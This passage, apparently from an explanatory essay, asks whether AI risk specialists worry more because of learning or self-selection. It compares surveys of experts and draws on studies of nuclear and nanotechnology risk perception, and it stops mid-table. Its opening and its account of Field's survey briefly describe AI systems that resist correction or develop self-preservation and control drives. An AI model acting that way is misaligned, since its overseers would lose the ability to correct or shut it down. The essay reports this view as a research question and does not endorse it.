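# Does studying a danger make people more worried? AI risk specialists, their community and their credibility

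## Who is worried about catastrophic AI risk, and how far apart are the groups?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. The best-known argument for taking it seriously is roughly that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every task, but nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend, or to check which goals it has. A capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction, and people could permanently lose control over the future. Other arguments start from human misuse, such as a small group designing a virus with AI's help or a government using AI to make its rule permanent. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that also covers disasters humanity would survive, such as one that kills a tenth of the world's population.

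Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to near certainty. People who work on the problem full time give some of the highest estimates, and many of them belong to one closely connected community. They may have learned something that others have missed, or they may have chosen this work because they were already worried. Anyone deciding how far to trust these specialists needs to know which explanation accounts for more of their worry. The answer depends in part on who counts as an expert and what each group has said.

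### Four groups of experts

Machine learning researchers design, train and test AI systems. Surveys usually identify them by their publications. Most work on technical problems unrelated to human extinction.

AI safety specialists work on preventing catastrophes from AI. Some train models, while others are policy analysts, philosophers or grant-makers. Many belong to the AI safety community, a network of researchers, funders, forums and training programmes focused on catastrophic AI risk. Much of it has roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good, and in the rationalist movement, a largely online circle interested in how to reason well.

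Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions, such as who will win an election next spring. They need no special knowledge of AI. Nobody knows whether their skill carries over to events decades away, because nobody has a scored record of forecasts that far ahead.

Staff at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind see new models before outsiders do, and their pay depends on their company's success. The groups overlap, since an engineer on a company's safety team is also a machine learning researcher and an AI safety specialist.

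Press reports often refer to "AI experts", a phrase that can cover people from different fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, surveys one much-quoted group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in waves. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so more than half were economists or think-tank staff.

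### Kinds of familiarity, and two ways worry can arise

Knowing a lot about AI can mean several things. Technical familiarity is knowledge of how a technology works, gained by building or studying it. Familiarity with the risk arguments is knowledge of the literature arguing that the technology is dangerous. Everyday familiarity is experience of using a technology, such as a chatbot, or living near one, such as a power station.

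A person can easily have one kind of familiarity without the others. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked machine learning researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, only 10.3% chose the top answer, which was for people with a particular interest in the topic. The bottom answer was for people who could not remember thinking about it. A researcher who chooses that answer might have plenty of technical and everyday familiarity with AI, because she has published at a leading conference and uses a chatbot to write her code, yet she may never have read anything about AI catastrophe.

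A learning effect is a change in a person's concern caused by studying the hazard. For example, a student might put the risk at 2%, read the arguments for a year, and then put it at 20% because of what she read.

A selection effect is a difference between groups that arises because people who already held a view were more likely to join a group, stay in it or answer a survey. If worried students are the ones who apply for AI safety jobs, staff in the field will be more worried than other graduates even if nobody changes their mind at work.

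Working on AI can also lower concern, as can selection into the field. An engineer may become less worried after watching models fail at simple tasks, and a company may attract people who never believed the warnings. A survey taken on a single date shows only the combined result of these effects.

### What each group has answered

The longest-running evidence on machine learning researchers comes from AI Impacts, which has ties to the AI safety community. Its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, about 15% of those invited. Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The version that commentators usually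 quote went to 1,321 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which means that a minority gave very high answers.

AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, which left 1,580 respondents after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median had doubled to 10%. That overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and a few more of them choosing 10% can move the median there from 5%. With the three versions of the question pooled, 51% gave 10% or more, and on the version from 2023 the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.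 Answers also varied widely, with a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, as Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The most recent figures for AI safety specialists come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers polled attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The organisers cautioned that such a sample leans towards people who have already concluded that the risks deserve attention. Still, the two groups' answers overlap. About 26% of the machine learning researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a probability at least as high as the safety leaders' median of 25%.

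LEAP asked its experts a different question, and their estimates were far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, separately for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports expert figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when no scenario was specified.

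Evidence on AI company staff is much thinner. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety teams were over-represented. Individual estimates also come with different conditions. Irving named no period, whereas Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not agree to slow down, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

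In a more systematic study of a narrower subject, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company leaders also tend to expect faster progress than outside experts do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than those leaders describe when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

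An open-ended question gave a very different picture of researchers' worries. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries and asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, analysed 3,718 answers. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. A generous count would also include whether AI systems will do what people want (alignment and control, 4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), for a total of about a tenth at most. AI Impacts, which ran a rival survey, puts the UCL response rate at 4%.

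The general public is gloomier than experts about AI as a whole. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, September 2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Yet when LEAP asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, its public panel put the chance at 35% and its experts at 62%. One likely reason is that the public expects less from the technology. Portfolio reports that the public predicted slower progress than the experts on 71% of LEAP's forecasts.

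| Survey and source | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 machine learning authors | Chance that advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machine learning authors, from a sample of 1,580 | Same question | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
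| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| LEAP Wave 9 (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | Expert panel (277 people in Wave 2) | Chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years | Medians by 2030, 2050 and 2100: 0.08%, 1% and 2% if progress is slow; 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid |
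| LEAP Wave 9 (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Chance of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Medians: experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| UCL (Karanam) | Reported in 2025 | 3,718 answers from AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
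| Pew (Portfolio) | 2025 | AI experts and US adults | Whether AI's effect on the United States over twenty years will be positive | Positive: experts 56%, adults 17% |

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

In the last column, the figure for safety leaders is about a dozen times the figure for LEAP's experts, but much of that difference reflects the different questions the two groups were asked rather than different levels of worry.

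Estimates of risk depend partly on the outcome being forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists in several hazards, including nuclear weapons, biology and AI, estimated long-run risks from all causes. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The specialists' figure for extinction was thus about a third of their figure for mass death, and the superforecasters' was a ninth. Disempowerment, in which everyone lives but AI systems hold all the power, counts in the AI Impacts and summit questions but not in LEAP's. One respondent at the summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be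 bad.

The summit question also does not mention AI or any other cause, so respondents could include nuclear war or a pandemic. One wrote that most of their probability came from nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Some of the 25% is therefore not directly about AI, although most of it probably is, given the respondents' profession.

The estimates also differ because the questions cover different periods. The most-quoted AI Impacts question has no end date, the summit question runs to 2100, and LEAP's experts gave a figure about seven times higher for 2050 than for 2030.

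Risk estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to progress. The experts' estimate for 2100 rose fivefold under LEAP's rapid scenario, so two people who agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be can give very different overall estimates if they disagree about when it will arrive. Safety leaders expect it sooner. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that can automate over 90% of jobs was 2033, while the machine learning researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, though these definitions differ. Timing can explain only part of the gap in risk estimates, because earlier dates correlated only weakly with higher risk among the summit's respondents (r = −0.25).

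The UCL result needs a different kind of caution because it shows which risks researchers worry about most, not how likely they think those risks are. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. The December 2024 survey shows this pattern in a single sample. About half of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information and only 43% about AI causing a catastrophe. The UCL and AI Impacts findings are compatible, although commentators often cite them against each other.

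Some critics object to the risk estimates themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, aren't based on a validated model or method. One of its authors advises LEAP, so the objection is not to forecasting in general. AI Impacts concedes that its respondents' guesses are rough, but replies that every policy on AI already rests on someone's guess about the future. Both points seem right, and together they favour using the surveys to compare groups rather than to measure the danger.

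The fairest comparisons put one question to several groups at the same time. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100, while the median specialist gave 12%, more than five times as much. In LEAP's 2026 question about a much smaller disaster, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. The questions and panels differ, and four years separate them, but superforecasters seem to disagree with specialists about the most extreme outcomes rather than about whether AI will do serious harm. The written reasons in Wave 9 suggest one source of such disagreement. Some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

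## In other fields, does knowing a hazard well raise or lower concern?

In studies of hazards from X-rays to hydrogen bombs, knowledge sometimes went with less worry and sometimes with more, depending on what kind of knowledge it was and who had it. The studies looked at versions of an idea from the 1970s, when plans for nuclear power stations met growing protest. Many engineers then believed that people feared reactors because they did not understand them. If that were right, learning how a reactor works would lower concern, and the same might hold for other technologies.

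### How experts and lay people ranked hazards

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of early work in *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science*. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate the risk of dying that each of 30 activities and technologies posed to American society as a whole. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The lay participants, all in Oregon, were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students and 25 members of the Active Club, a service club for business and professional people. A fourth group was 15 risk assessment experts from around the country. The researchers averaged each group's scores and ranked the hazards from 1, the riskiest, to 30.

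| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth, below bicycles. To find out why, Slovic's group asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is delayed and whether one accident could kill many people. The group then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce these qualities to two main dimensions. "Dread" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and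 benefits. "Unknown" describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both in a chart of 81 hazards.

Lay people's risk scores closely followed dread, while the experts' scores followed the number of deaths in an average year, which was tiny for American reactors and around 50,000 for motor vehicles. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about what the word "risk" means. In the original study, League members and students guessed that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list. They were worried about a disastrous year, so a lecture on annual death rates would have told them nothing new.

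Technical knowledge goes with less concern about some sources of radiation and more concern about others. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the lay groups ranked them between seventeenth and twenty-fourth. *The perception gap* (Slovic, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) describes the same pattern among radiation specialists. Most of them rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but they see more danger in medical X-rays and in radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas. The public seems to be at ease with X-rays because they are familiar. Most people have had one, seen a direct benefit and come to no obvious harm. Someone who has studied what radiation does to the body knows that the harm would not be obvious.

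### Doubts about the gap between experts and the public

The 15 experts in the ranking included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, who did not necessarily know much about reactors, and this is one of several reasons to be careful with the field's most famous result. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared how experts and the public judge risks. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic traits known to correlate with judgements of risk, such as age, sex and education.

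In the United States, white men tend to rate many kinds of hazards as less serious than women and minorities do, which researchers call the white male effect. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Yale Law School professor Dan Kahan discusses a national study of about 1,800 people that traced the effect for environmental risks to a subset of white men with strongly hierarchical and individualistic values. The other white men were not unusually calm. If a study's experts are mostly white men and its lay people are not, a gap can appear between them even if expertise has no effect. There is a hint of this in Slovic's ranking, where the Active Club's members put nuclear power eighth and the League's put it first, although the Club's members had no more training in risk assessment.

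Evidence on accuracy was even thinner. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe found only one earlier study that had checked people's estimates of risk against the true figures. Its experts, again a mixed group of 15, estimated annual frequencies of death more accurately than lay people did. This was a favourable test for experts, though, because deaths have been counted, while there is no comparable count for a disaster that has never happened.

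Nine studies are too few to show that expertise makes no difference, and Rowe and Wright mainly complained that nobody had tested this properly. A proper test would compare people who differ only in what they know.

### Which scientists are the experts?

Comparing scientists with each other removes part of the problem, since all of them have a long technical education. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers in the United States about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk overall, wanted stricter environmental management, and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented.

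Where people worked also mattered, whatever their field. Scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see nuclear energy and waste as riskier than those who consulted for business, worked for federal organisations or did research in private laboratories. Toxicologists' views of chemical risks differed between industry, universities and government too.

The difference between fields could come from what each one knows. A physicist knows how fast nuclear waste decays, a chemist how it might corrode its container, and a biologist what happens when some of it reaches a river, but none of them is trained to judge whether an agency will look after a burial site properly for centuries. Nearly everyone is at the limits of their expertise on a question as broad as the safety of nuclear waste. In a later paper, *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argued that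 worldviews and values influence scientists' judgements of risk as they do the public's, particularly at those limits.

The difference between employers is harder to explain by knowledge alone. Perhaps people at federal laboratories learned reassuring things that university scientists did not know. Perhaps people who already distrusted nuclear power preferred not to work there, or staff found it uncomfortable to doubt a programme that paid their salaries. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but it does show how much the answer depends on which expert is asked. Two reporters could each have truthfully quoted an expert on nuclear waste, but the one who asked a physicist at a federal laboratory would probably have heard a calmer answer than the one who asked a biologist at a state university.

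### The nanotechnology experiment

Separating learning from selection takes an experiment, in which the researcher decides who learns. Nanotechnology, which makes and manipulates materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good subject for Kahan and his colleagues in the 2000s because most Americans had barely heard of it. Polls had found that the few who knew about it were much more likely than others to think its benefits would outweigh its risks. Some commentators concluded that support would grow as awareness spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), which reported the experiment in *Nature Nanotechnology*, calls this the familiarity hypothesis.

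Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) describe the design in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier working paper. In December 2006 they surveyed about 1,850 adults from a large online panel, weighted to match the US population. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two short paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, such as stronger materials, better treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other listed possible dangers: some of the materials might harm people who breathe them in or damage the environment, and invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether slightly or much greater. An earlier pollster had questioned the same people before and after giving them information, but Kahan's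 team used separate groups because people questioned twice may change their answers to seem open-minded.

The researchers also measured values with 30 statements about how society should work. One set placed people on a scale from individualism, which favours leaving people and markets alone, to communitarianism, which favours collective responsibility. The other set placed them on a scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism. According to the theory behind the study, individualists and hierarchists tend to dismiss claims of environmental danger because those claims would justify restraining business or reflect badly on people in authority. Communitarians and egalitarians believe such claims more readily because they already blame commerce and industry for selfishness and inequality.

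Among people who had read only the definition, those who had heard more about nanotechnology were again more favourable. Of those who had previously heard "some" or "a lot" about it, 81% expected the benefits to outweigh the risks and 17% expected the reverse. Among those who had heard little or nothing, the split was 47% to 40%. But giving newcomers more information did not change their average view. On a four-point scale where higher numbers mean a more favourable view, they averaged 2.51 whether or not they read the two paragraphs. If knowledge had produced the first group's approval, the information should have made newcomers more favourable too.

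The flat average hid opposite effects in two groups. The two paragraphs of information made hierarchical individualists more favourable, with an average of 2.81 compared with 2.65 without them, and egalitarian communitarians less favourable, with 2.57 compared with 2.73. Kahan's chapter gives the published version of this result, which comes from a statistical model that holds prior familiarity constant. Without the information, an estimated 61% of both groups thought the benefits greater. With it, an estimated 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians did. These percentages make the split look larger than the raw averages do, since each group's average moved by only about a sixth of a point.

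People who knew about nanotechnology liked it, but the survey found that they were also less worried than others about nuclear power, genetically modified food, mad cow disease, private gun ownership, the internet and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology cannot explain why they worried less about mad cow disease, so something else must have made them both relaxed about risk in general and likely to hear about a new technology. The best predictors of having heard about nanotechnology were education, being male, being white and holding individualistic values. The researchers estimated that a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualistic views had a 63% chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10% for an African American who was otherwise average. Kahan, quoted in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), said that the polls "have been confusing cause with effect".

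Much of the correlation looks like a selection effect. People who already viewed technology favourably chose to read about it, just as religious believers may be more likely than others to study the philosophy of religion. If so, a poll of well-informed people would show what kind of person seeks out information, but little about how that information affects people who haven't sought it.

The experiment shows that the poll result does not prove that knowledge reassures people, but it does not show what serious study does, for example to an egalitarian who spends five years in a nanotechnology laboratory. Participants read only two paragraphs, and "familiar" meant only that a person reported having heard of the subject. The paragraphs were also deliberately balanced, and stronger evidence on one side might have moved everyone the same way. Values and background together explained only a small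 part of who had heard of nanotechnology. Kahan also suspects that his scales, developed with Americans, would work poorly if simply translated for use in Sweden or Brazil.

*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, published in 2007 by Dietram Scheufele and colleagues, compares two US surveys and offers suggestive evidence. Scientists who worked on nanotechnology were more optimistic than the public about its benefits but more concerned about some environmental and long-term health effects. As with X-rays, the people with technical knowledge worried about particular physical harms that others had thought less about. The scientists had also chosen the field, so they may have been optimistic before they entered it.

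About 80% of the experiment's participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet about 90% gave an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, used the same survey and found that people's feelings about the technology largely drove their views of the risk. Earlier experiments had shown that people who already disagree, for example about whether the death penalty deters murder, can move further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. The polarisation over nanotechnology is more surprising because most participants had no such settled belief to defend. Their general outlook was enough to determine which paragraph they took more seriously.

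The apparent source of the information also mattered. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises a follow-up experiment that attributed arguments for and against nanotechnology to fictional policy experts. Participants tended to adopt the position of the expert whose values seemed to resemble their own, whichever side that expert took. When experts with familiar values appeared on both sides, people with different outlooks moved closer together. Two people could therefore learn the same facts about a hazard from different experts and end up further apart.

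### The certainty trough

All these studies sort people by how much they know. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, suggested sorting them instead by their relationship to the place where the knowledge is made. The idea came from his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. It draws on 140 interviews with engineers, officers and officials, many of whom had strong opinions about how precisely a missile could hit its target.

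The United States had never fired its long-range missiles over the North Pole at the Soviet Union, so any figure for their wartime accuracy depended on test flights over other routes, component tests, and calculations to fill the gaps. MacKenzie noticed that people closer to the work were not always more confident in the figures.

The engineers and analysts who produced the figures were closest to the missile programme. They knew which tests had gone badly and which assumptions had filled the gaps, so they were fairly uncertain, even if they believed in the missile. People who relied on the figures without producing them, such as programme managers and military planners, were a little further away. They were committed to the programme and saw only a number in a briefing, without the arguments behind it, and they were the most certain. People alienated from the programme or committed to a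 rival one, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were furthest away. They had a motive to look for weak points and no reason to trust the institution's assurances, so they were very uncertain.

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), MacKenzie suggested that uncertainty about a technology is fairly high among the people who produce knowledge about it, dips among those at a middle distance from that work, and rises again among those further away. The dip is the certainty trough. He contrasted this pattern with the common expectation that the people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and the ignorant fear it. He thought several pieces of research fitted his pattern, but he offered it as a schematic curve, and nobody had measured the uncertainty at each distance.

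The trough describes doubt, and whether doubt leads to worry depends on the claim. An engineer who doubts that a reactor's emergency cooling will work has reason to worry more than a manager who has read only that it passed inspection, while an engineer who doubts a frightening forecast has reason to worry less. If MacKenzie was right, people who use a technology every day, or run the organisation that owns it, may judge its uncertainties less well than the people who built it. A survey that grouped them all as "industry experts" would obscure that difference.

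The far end of the curve has a selection problem like the one the nanotechnology study revealed. Many supporters of bombers had a stake in the argument before they examined any test results, and they did not come to doubt missiles by moving away from missile research. Their doubts could still be correct, because critics of a technology sometimes find errors that its supporters have missed.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the scheme in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of the computer models that project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. Lahsen had spent time among climate modellers and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She objected, among other things, that producers and users are hard to tell apart in this field, so there is no single place of production from which to measure everyone's distance. A global climate model combines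 components for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and different teams build them. A scientist who writes the code for clouds may take the ocean component largely on trust, which makes her a producer of one part and a user of another.

Lahsen also questioned whether producers are the best judges of what they produce. Modellers spend years on their simulations, and some told her it was easy to start treating the simulated world as the real one. They had also invested their careers in the models and needed to persuade outsiders that the results were useful, which made it awkward to dwell on the faults. Atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with observations had technical knowledge of the atmosphere but were less attached to the models. They were sometimes better at spotting where a model went wrong, although MacKenzie's scheme places them further from it.

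Lahsen's modellers knew that their models had flaws and could discuss them at length, but they had difficulty keeping those flaws in mind while they worked. This shows that closeness to a technology brings both a detailed knowledge of its faults and a reason to overlook them. It does not refute MacKenzie's account of missiles, where the people who calculated accuracy were more clearly separated from the people who planned with it.

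### Learning not to be afraid at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson, another anthropologist, studied what happens to people as they join a community of specialists. In the late 1980s he began fieldwork among scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the two laboratories that designed America's nuclear weapons. Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he wanted to know how intelligent and mostly likeable people could design hydrogen bombs without being frightened by them. He described what he found in his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

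Gusterson found that the laboratory's scientists were a mixed group rather than uniformly militarist. Some were conservatives and others were liberals, including people who had opposed the Vietnam War, and a good number went to church. Many had taken the job because the physics was interesting, the equipment was superb and the alternatives in universities or ordinary industry looked worse. Not all of them arrived with a worked-out defence of nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing war by threatening a devastating reply. Many developed one, or became more comfortable with deterrence, after they joined.

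Gusterson describes the process as a kind of initiation. A new scientist waited for a security clearance while investigators went through his private life. Clearance admitted him to secret areas and to conversations he could not repeat to his family, so his colleagues strongly influenced how he thought about his work. They discussed weapons in technical terms, joked about them, and shared a conviction that the bombs existed so that nobody would ever use them. A scientist did not have to settle every moral question for himself, because the people he most respected seemed to have settled them already.

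The most important step was a nuclear test. A designer might spend years on a device, defend the design against sceptical colleagues, and then wait in a control room in Nevada while it exploded underground. When the explosion matched his calculations, he had seen directly that such a destructive force could be predicted. Over a career, repeated tests made the weapons feel controllable.

Some of this was simply learning. Someone who has helped to design a warhead's safety features may have good reasons to worry less about an accidental explosion than someone who hasn't. But a successful test provides evidence only about the device, not about what a frightened president would do in a crisis or whether a radar operator would mistake a flock of geese for an attack. Gusterson argued that the tests nevertheless supported the scientists' faith in deterrence as a whole, because each one was a symbolic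 display of human mastery over these weapons. The scientists' confidence extended to political questions on which their technical knowledge gave them no special authority.

Selection played a part as well. Anyone who thought the work plainly evil was unlikely to apply, and a scientist who came to think so could leave. Gusterson also arrived after most of the scientists had joined, so he had to rely partly on their memories of what they used to believe. We therefore can't tell from his evidence how much of the difference between Livermore and the rest of the country came from joining the lab. But selection is unlikely to explain all of it, because many of the scientists started without firm views and their later confidence closely followed the steps of their training.

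Gusterson applied the same analysis to the anti-nuclear activists who protested at the laboratory's gates. They too had learned how to feel about the bomb by studying it with people they admired, and they came away more afraid. They watched films about Hiroshima, listened to doctors describe what a warhead would do to their own city, and attended workshops that encouraged them to imagine their families' deaths and talk about their terror. Some could remember a time when they had hardly thought about nuclear war.

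## Among AI researchers, are those who know the risk arguments more worried?

Gusterson's weapons designers and protesters had studied different things, so it is hard to tell how knowledge affected either group's fears. Machine learning researchers are easier to compare with one another, because nearly all have long technical training but only some have read the literature on AI catastrophe. In the surveys so far, those who know the risk arguments are somewhat more worried than those who don't. The link is weak, though, and may exist because worried people look for the arguments.

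People on each side of the debate suspect the other side of ignorance. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 671 machine learning researchers how much people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. In the journal version of the survey (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", although they may have had the general public in mind. A smaller survey led its author to suspect instead that many sceptics are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety.

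### What Field's respondents knew

Severin Field measured researchers' knowledge and beliefs in the same survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA:AI, a research programme in Cambridge whose participants include AI safety researchers. Field invited 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and ERA:AI's own fellows.

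About 10% replied, which gave 111 respondents. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship. Fewer of the safety researchers probably answered the questions about beliefs, because every average Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths, as it would be if seven had answered.

Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from reviews of AI safety research and four from standard machine learning courses.

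| Term | Meaning | Share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
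| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which a computer learns from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data | 43% |
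| Markov random fields | A way to model many variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% |

Most of the researchers surveyed knew little about instrumental convergence, an idea that safety specialists treat as basic, and 21% knew at least "a fair amount" about it. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, and people who quote the survey may repeat that.

### Tools and agents

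Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The statements fell into two clusters, meaning that people who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others in it.

Field calls the first cluster the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People who hold it think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. They also tend to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The second cluster is the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People who hold this view expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control,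 and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Safety researchers leaned towards the second view, but how much they differed from their colleagues varied by statement. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
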